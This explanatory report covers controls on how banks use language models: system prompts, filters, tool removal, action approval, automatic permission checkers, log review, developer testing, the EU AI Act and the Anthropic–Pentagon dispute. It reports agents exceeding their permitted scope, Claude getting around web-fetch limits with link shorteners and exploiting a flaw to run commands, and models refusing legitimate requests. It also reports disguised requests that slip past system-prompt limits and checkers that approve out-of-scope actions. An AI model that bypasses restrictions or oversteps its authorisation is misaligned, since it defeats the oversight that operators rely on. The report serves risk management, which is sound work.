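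A survey that recruits people online may attract heavier users of AI than the average bank employee, and a company that sells software for detecting unapproved AI benefits from reporting a high figure. An employee who checked a spelling and one who uploaded customer files would both answer yes to "Have you used a tool your employer hasn't approved?" A survey can therefore show that unapproved use exists, but is a poor measure of how much of it is dangerous. Traffic records from the bank's own devices give a more reliable minimum for unapproved use.

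Employees have more reason to use a personal AI account if the approved assistant keeps refusing ordinary requests. A bank that tightens its controls should therefore measure how many legitimate requests those controls block.

### Instructions to the model

The bank can write its limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software sends to the language model before each request. The prompt might describe the assistant's role, list permitted and forbidden tasks, and give a standard reply for anything else. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) argues that an assistant in a regulated product should refuse or redirect out-of-scope requests even when it could answer them correctly, and that developers should test for this explicitly. However, the model receives both the instructions and the request as text, and its training makes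 it likely, but not guaranteed, to give the instructions priority.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models do so. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow roles, including a banking helper and a medical scheduler, and tested them on 20 open-weight models (whose developers publish the model files) and six closed ones. The full English test gives each assistant 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a general-knowledge exam. The researchers then used another language model to disguise the off-topic questions so that they seemed to belong to the assistant's role. The table gives the English results for some of the models.

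| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
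| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plainly off-topic questions, while Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model from the same company, answered about 5%. A bank that tests its instructions on one model and then switches to a cheaper one can't assume the result will still hold.

Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into one score, which was 80 out of 100 for Mistral (24B) and 78 for Qwen-3 (235B). But if 99,000 of a bank's 100,000 requests were legitimate, Mistral would refuse about 26,600 legitimate requests at these rates, and Qwen about 940. Most banks would surely prefer Qwen and find another way to catch the disguised requests.

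Answering one off-topic question can also make a model less likely to refuse others for the rest of the conversation. In the test of a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) normally refused 99.6% of plainly off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. Starting a new conversation for each loan file might limit this effect.

Reminders help some models. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of the legitimate ones. But the same reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3 (27B) answered from 74% to 37%.

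All of these models are now old, and exam questions are very different from what a bank worries about. An assistant that refuses to answer a chemistry question may still give its opinion on a loan, because it is there to discuss the loan file.

### Newer tests of stated limits

The tests from 2026 mostly concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 maintenance tasks to each of three products, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. A typical request was to delete old files, without saying that the user meant only their own. Depending on the product, 13 to 54 of the 128 tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope. The researchers then stated which owner, component and environment the permission covered, and no agent attempted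 an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. Two of the agents also completed more tasks correctly, 94% and 99% instead of 25% and 34%.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar result by deleting the statement of what the user had authorised, which raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%. The paper interprets the 0% less favourably, as a sign that the agent was matching the words of the statement instead of inferring the limits of the task. This matters less where a bank has stated its limits, but no statement will cover everything. *SNARE* (2026) asked four agents only to move a database to a new format, and all four leaked production credentials. About one in five of its harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions, but its scenarios are designed to provoke them, so the rate in ordinary work may well be lower.

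Models also kept to stated limits less reliably in open-ended work. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), people used language models to help probe computer networks for weaknesses, with explicit restrictions on which networks to test. In one session, the model found a network that wasn't on the list and tested it without asking. Tasks that keep revealing new targets probably give an agent more chances to exceed its limits than a clean-up job with a definite end.

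These results give banks a practical reason to write precise inventory entries. An entry that specifies who may use a system, on which data and for which decision can go almost directly into the system prompt. An entry such as "supports credit decisions" would be too vague to give either the model or a reviewer much guidance.

The bank then has to test whether the instructions work, and ordinary quality scores may not be enough to establish this. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) includes a small trial in which an agent was given ten out-of-scope requests. The agent seldom recognised them as out of scope, but the language model used to grade its answers consistently rated those answers clear and relevant.

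Testing each request once isn't enough either, because the answers vary. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) recommends repeating a request many times in fresh sessions and estimating the probability of each kind of answer. If an assistant breaks a rule 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs will show no breach. As with the audit sample, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The bank can repeat the runs with and without an instruction to measure the instruction's effect.

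### Filters that classify requests

A filter is a separate program that reads requests before they reach the assistant. It is often a small model, trained on examples, that estimates the probability that a request is out of scope and flags the request if that probability is above a chosen threshold. Because the filter is separate, a request worded to override the system prompt still has to get past it.

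Suppose employees make 100,000 requests a month and 1% are out of scope. A filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | In scope | Out of scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,980 | 900 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 97,020 | 100 | 97,120 |
| All requests | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 alarms (31%) are correct. The filter is fairly accurate, but in-scope requests outnumber out-of-scope ones 99 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If employee training cut the out-of-scope share to 0.1%, the filter would raise 2,088 alarms, and only 90 of them (4%) would be correct. Reviewers would then have less reason to take each alarm seriously, even though employees were making fewer out-of-scope requests.

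Reviewing 2,880 alarms at five minutes each takes 240 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. Line managers know whether a request made sense, but they may benefit from the unapproved use, just as a model's owner may when signing an attestation. Compliance staff are more independent, though they may not realise that "what are the weak points here?" is a normal question about a loan file. A sensible approach is for compliance staff to decide each case after managers explain the request. Reviewers should also look for patterns. Forty alarms from one team about the same task suggest that the team needs a use the bank hasn't considered, and someone should propose it for approval.

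The bank could avoid most of this work by letting the filter block requests automatically, but the filter would then block 1,980 legitimate requests a month. That may be justified for the uses that could do the most harm, but an alarm is usually enough for the rest.

The 100 missed requests are hard to find because they make up only about 0.1% of the unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read about 2,900 unflagged requests at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. The bank could instead plant requests it knows are out of scope and count how many the filter flags. This takes less effort, but it works only if the planted requests resemble what employees really write.

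Filters that sort requests by topic have a more basic weakness, which is that permitted and prohibited requests can share a topic. "Summarise this application" and "assess this application" do, and only the second is out of scope. Checking the system's answers may work better, because employees can ask for a recommendation in many ways, but a summary that ends "this loan should be declined" is fairly easy to recognise.

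### Removing access to data and tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To send an email, it writes a structured request that names the email tool and gives the address and message. Ordinary software then reads the request and sends the email using the bank's credentials. If the bank removes the tool and the credentials, the model can still write the request, but the software can't send the email.

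An instruction, by contrast, only makes the email less likely. Suppose an assistant has an email tool and an instruction never to contact customers, and it breaks the instruction once in 10,000 tasks. At 2,000 tasks a day, it would email a customer about once every five days. Without the tool, it would send no emails by that route, even if someone hid text in a loan file telling the model to send one (an attack known as prompt injection), or the developer released a version that followed instructions less reliably. The bank therefore doesn't have to retest this limit for every new version, as it would have to retest an instruction.

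The same approach works for data. The software can give the assistant read-only access to just the loan file that the officer has open.

Removing a tool is less reliable if the remaining tools can do the same job. A web browser can submit forms as well as read pages, and an agent that can run commands can do nearly anything its account permits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from the company's own work with Claude. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

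Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The account covers only the cases that Anthropic found, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a bank shouldn't assume that an agent will treat an obstacle as a prohibition, because the fetch tool already had limits in its software and Claude found another service that got around them.

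Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is the firmer measure because it doesn't depend on what Claude does. A bank could do the same. If its assistant needs the web to look up company accounts, the bank could instead allow a short list of websites and block all others. A list of forbidden sites would be weaker because nobody can list every service that might provide a way around it.

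### Approval of individual actions

When an assistant needs a risky tool to do its job, the bank can have the software hold each action until a person approves it.

The main doubt is whether people can check an agent's actions well at high volume. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, the checks take about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. The reviewer may then stop checking, as the card underwriters may have done.

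The bank could require approval less often, such as only for actions that move money or contact a customer. If those are 5% of the actions, a reviewer has 100 to check and can finish in under two hours. The bank can also plant wrong actions to test the reviewer's attention, but it needs a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If the reviewer rejects six out of ten, the true rate at which they catch wrong actions could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%.

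There is some evidence that pausing for approval helps keep agents to what they were asked to do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises Qu and colleagues' results from about 7,500 runs, in which a product that asks before continuing took unrequested actions much less often than products that carry on by default. The products differ in other ways too, so the pause may not explain the whole gap.

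A user can also widen the limits by accident when approving a step. *Beyond Automation* describes another session in which the language model offered several next steps, including testing a network outside the permitted scope. The participant chose that step, and the model treated the choice as authorisation, continuing even after identifying the network as absent from the original list. In a bank, this would amount to approving an extension of use with one click. The software should therefore reject any action outside the approved use, even if the user has agreed to it.

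### Automatic permission checkers

Another response to the volume problem is to have a second language model approve the actions. All three coding products that Yang and colleagues tested have such a permission checker. Under the original, incomplete requests, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found, so the checkers had no access to those rules. The researchers then tested the checkers on the same actions with and without a statement of the rules.

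| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without the rules | With the rules | Permitted actions blocked, without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small (only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code), but both kinds of error fell for all three products. Moving a filter's threshold normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

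Using a stronger model without stating the rules didn't help. Codex's checker approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with the stronger model, up from 77. Claude Code's errors fell from ten in 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the final stage, which the product treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

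Even with the rules, the checkers made mistakes that human approvers could easily make too. Some commands give only a job number, not the job's owner. When checkers couldn't see the earlier results that identified the owner, they approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could. An approval screen at a bank should likewise show the customer, the account and the reason for a payment as well as its reference number.

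In one run, Codex's checker also gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation and a medium rating for risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A bank should decide in advance whether low risk can excuse a missing permission. If it can, staff could start any number of small unapproved uses without a review.

An automatic checker can reasonably handle routine actions if the bank has stated the scope and tests the checker regularly. People can then spend their time on the few actions that would be hard to undo.

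### Review of logs

Logs can reveal uses that nobody thought to forbid, though they don't directly prevent them. A useful log for a language model records the request, the documents the model read, its answer, and every tool it tried to use, including failed attempts. Repeated failures followed by a success through a different tool would be a warning sign of the persistence that Anthropic described.

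Nobody at a large organisation can read all of this, so reviewers have to search it in stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million records of its own tests and other activity after an earlier search missed one of four incidents in which Claude gained access to outside systems. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed about 96 working years to review them at a minute each. The earlier search missed the incident because it left out a set of records that nobody realised were relevant, much as an audit can't sample a model that is missing from the inventory.

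Zhou points out that detailed logs can hold sensitive requests and answers for longer than the organisation is allowed to keep them. A bank could delete the text of ordinary requests after a few months and keep only the time, the team and the type of task, but it would then be unable to investigate older cases properly.

Logs are most useful when the bank connects them to its decisions. Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant to summarize an application file, never opens the file, and declines the application 40 seconds later. No other control would have flagged this, because the request was in scope, the summary was accurate, and the assistant used no forbidden tool. If this happens in most of the officer's cases, the assistant is in effect making the lending decisions.

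## What developers can check and limit when they do not know the uses

A bank can tell from its records that a loan officer declined an application 40 seconds after asking a language model for a summary. The model's developer sees at most the request and the answer, and never learns whether the officer opened the file. But the developer knows what kinds of text it trained the model on, how the model did in tests before release, and which mistakes kept coming back. The bank would struggle to discover most of this for itself. Validating a use requires facts from both companies.

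### Vendor models that the vendor keeps replacing

Banks already face a milder version of this problem when they buy a scorecard, because the vendor may keep its code, data and method secret. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept this but say that the principles of model risk management still apply, so the bank remains responsible for the model. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data, compare its results with actual outcomes, and justify any changes it makes to suit its business.

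The FDIC's 2025 procedures for examiners divide the work between the vendor and the bank. The vendor may supply evidence about the model's design and intended use, test results, known limitations and ongoing performance figures. The bank then tests the model for its own use, for instance by comparing it with another model, and monitors the results on its own customers.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so these rules apply to a language model only by analogy. A list of known limitations is as useful for a language model as for a scorecard. For example, the developer might warn that the model tends to invent figures when a scanned table is blurred. The developer's test results are less useful, because the developer may never have tried the model on a loan file, whereas a scorecard vendor builds its product to rank borrowers and tests it on them.

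The analogy with bank models is also weaker when a model is updated. The FDIC's procedures prompt examiners to check whether a bank revalidates a model after material changes and keeps earlier versions. A bank that uses a language model over the internet can't keep the old version, because the developer runs the model and decides when to retire it.

A new version of a model can be better on average but worse for one use. Suppose its rate of serious errors in loan-file summaries rises from 1% to 4%. If the bank reruns 300 files and rejects any version that makes eight or more serious errors, it will catch this decline about nine times in ten. It will reject a version whose error rate is still 1% about once in 100 times. But if the bank runs such a test for each of 60 separately approved uses, about half of all updates will produce at least one false alarm. Each round of tests would also take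 reviewers about 3,000 hours, so four new versions a year would require seven or eight full-time reviewers.

A fixed version would avoid much of this work. The US Defense Department had such an arrangement for Anthropic's Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a dispute described below. Once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut it down. Any successor had to replace it completely, and the department and its cloud providers tested each successor before approving it. A bank could ask for something similar, at least for long enough to test the next version, but it would wait longer for improvements.

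### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers can't test every use, so they test for abilities that would be dangerous whatever the customer's purpose. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defined a "High" level, where a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, where it could create new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also tied stronger safeguards to higher levels of capability.

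A typical test breaks a harmful project into steps, such as finding a flaw in a program and then writing code to exploit it. Testers give the model tools and repeated attempts. They often use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, to learn what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

To judge whether a model is fit for a job, a bank needs to know how often it fails in ordinary work, whereas a developer checking for dangerous abilities needs to know the best it can do with persistence and good tools. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of computer system in 5% of attempts. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success and will know when one works, so the developer should take that 5% very seriously. If the same model summarises loan files correctly 95% of the time, a bank that processes 2,000 files a day will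 get about 100 bad summaries a day without knowing which ones they are.

A success in a capability test is also stronger evidence than a failure. One success shows that the model can do the task, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore acted on inconclusive results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

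A bank can still learn from these tests. If a developer rates a model as highly capable at cyberattacks, for instance, the bank has good reason to give it less access to internal systems. But a low rating does not show whether the model reads payslips correctly.

### What a benchmark score shows

Developers also publish system cards, reports on new models that usually include benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a marking scheme. A test is valid only for particular uses, so a high score supports using a model as a loan-file assistant only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the assistant's work. A model could do very well on multiple-choice finance questions and still miss a contradiction between two payslips in a 40-page file.

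Many benchmarks are weak evidence even for the abilities they are supposed to measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) and found recurring problems in how researchers defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

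The missing statistics matter when scores are close. If one model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 78%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, treating the two sets of answers as independent, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. A developer can estimate this uncertainty fairly easily. It is harder to show that the questions represent the ability the test is named after, and harder still to show that a particular bank needs that ability.

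Bean and colleagues recommended first defining the ability being tested, then choosing tasks that represent it, checking whether the questions had leaked into the training data, and analysing the errors. A bank would benefit most from the error analysis, because a finding such as "the model usually fails when two documents disagree" is more useful to a reviewer than an overall score of 91%.

Benchmarks remain a reasonable way to choose which models to test. A bank that uses published scores to narrow ten models to three will probably save time, and it can correct a poor ranking among the three with its own tests on loan files.

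### Limits in usage policies

Developers also restrict uses by contract. Anthropic's usage policy restricts, among other things, "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", as the California court quotes it. This is similar to a limit on how a bank uses a model, except that the developer imposes it on customers whose operations it can't inspect.

Developers' usage policies can differ in ways that matter to a bank. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy set extra requirements for financial uses such as loan approvals, including review by a qualified professional, but only where the model's output went directly to consumers. Those requirements probably would not have applied to an assistant that advises loan officers inside a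 bank. The assistant's compliance with OpenAI's policy would have depended largely on whether an officer's agreement after 40 seconds counted as human review.

Neither company could determine that from the text of a request. A developer also has to write one policy for customers ranging from students to banks, so it can't easily specify how long a review should take or which documents an officer should read, though a bank can.

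Developers can also train limits into a model, and these apply even when a customer has a legitimate reason to cross them. A public health agency and a would-be poisoner might ask similar questions about a disease, and a model given only the question can't reliably tell them apart. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. According to the California court, Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make suitable uses possible.

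### What developers can see in their traffic

Developers monitor requests to enforce their policies. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful in real time, and sometimes intervene. A developer also sees patterns across customers, much as a bank supervisor can compare many banks' estimates for one borrower. If the model misreads scanned handwriting at 50 companies, each company may regard its few errors as bad luck, but the developer could notice the pattern and warn all of them.

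Published usage studies show only part of how people use a product. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, used automated classifiers to sort conversations by topic and purpose, and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. But the study covered only personal accounts, so it can't show how banks use the product.

A September 2025 study by Anthropic covered business customers who connect their own software to Claude. In 77% of the records it sampled, customers mostly delegated tasks to the model, compared with about half in Anthropic's chat application. These figures come close to measuring reliance, but the record of a fully delegated task looks the same whether an expert checks the result or nobody does.

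Privacy terms further limit what a developer can see. A bank has good reasons to forbid a developer from keeping or reading requests that contain customers' financial information, but each restriction also removes a chance to detect misuse. The military version of Claude is an extreme case. Its monitor records risk scores but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The California court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. A customer with privacy terms this strict has to do all the monitoring itself.

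### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Like bank rules, the EU's AI Act starts from a stated purpose. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If the purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness, the provider must manage the risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

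This approach has the same problem with general-purpose AI that a bank's model inventory has. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. The Act therefore also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, however the models are used. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A company that builds a system on such a model has separate duties.

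Article 25 of the Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, makes a company the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. A German bank that bought an AI office assistant and set it up to assess applicants for personal loans would take on the provider's duties, even if it hadn't altered the underlying model.

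A separate test applies to companies that modify the model itself. Under guidance the Commission issued in July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses this threshold. A bank that adapts a model using a ten-thousandth of the original computing power stays far below it. In practice, a bank is much more likely to become a provider by changing a system's purpose than by modifying its model.

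The law is less clear when nobody decides to change the purpose. If one loan officer asks the office assistant whether to approve an application, it is hard to argue that the bank has modified the system's intended purpose. The argument is much stronger if the whole lending team does this every day with the managers' knowledge. The law gives no obvious number of requests that separates the two cases.

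### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new text of Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), helps companies that repurpose a system learn what its developer knows. When a company becomes the provider by changing a system's purpose, the original provider must give it sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A bank in that position would have a legal right to much of what American guidance only encourages it to obtain from a vendor.

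However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to add such a sentence to their terms, and they lose little by doing so unless they want to sell to lenders. A bank that ignored the sentence would take on the provider's duties but have no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them. This may be intended to discourage the use, but without that information the bank would be badly placed to find out that the use was unsafe.

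Another paragraph requires a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This suits a bank that openly builds a lending system on a developer's model, because the bank can negotiate before it starts and refuse to go ahead if the developer won't share enough.

The amendments also postponed several dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates, and National Law Review confirms that the delay covers credit assessment.

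| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

Except for systems meant for public authorities, listed high-risk systems that are on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. A bank might therefore hurry to launch a lending assistant in autumn 2027. It might then have to argue over whether each new version of the underlying model is a substantial modification.

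Unlike the rest of the Act, the bans that took effect this month don't depend only on intended purpose. They also cover a system whose provider never meant it to produce the banned material, if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. This approach suits general-purpose AI because the material is harmful in nearly every setting, so a developer can test for it without knowing the customer. But a recommendation to decline a loan is harmful only if it is wrong or unfair, which a developer can't judge without the applicant's file.

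### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's limits are harder to maintain when a powerful customer rejects them. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

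Anthropic's reasons were partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company's training and testing didn't show Claude to be safe for either use, and that Claude couldn't reliably carry out autonomous warfare. A bank's reviewers might restrict a model on similar grounds. But Anthropic also made two arguments that testing a model can't settle: that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that dropping the limits would contradict the company's values.

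The department argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should make military decisions, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in one meeting that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

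On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. His department issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts have ruled.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
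| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Risk defined in the law | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticising the government | Lawful response to a refused contract term |

The California court relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The department had justified the designation by saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, which the company couldn't do without such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

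In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. These refusals and the disagreement over the military operation left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority held that balancing such risks was a matter for the president and the secretary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

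The two accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than the results suggest. A model that nobody can alter from outside can still refuse a request because of its training. Testing before deployment would reveal common refusals, and the California court saw no explanation in the record of why the department's tests weren't enough. Rare refusals are harder to find. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 test requests will produce no refusal. This is a reason to test more and keep a backup, though it applies to any supplier that trains its models to refuse. Neither ruling decides whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

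In early September, Michael said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk despite the California ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings before.

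A bank has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, but it could have a similar disagreement with a developer. Suppose the developer's policy requires human review of credit decisions, and the bank believes its own tests justify automating small loans. The developer has no access to those tests, and the bank doesn't know why the developer wrote the rule. They would do better to agree before signing on who can grant an exception and how quickly. The bank also needs a second supplier or a manual process it can switch to, because it can't stop lending during a dispute.
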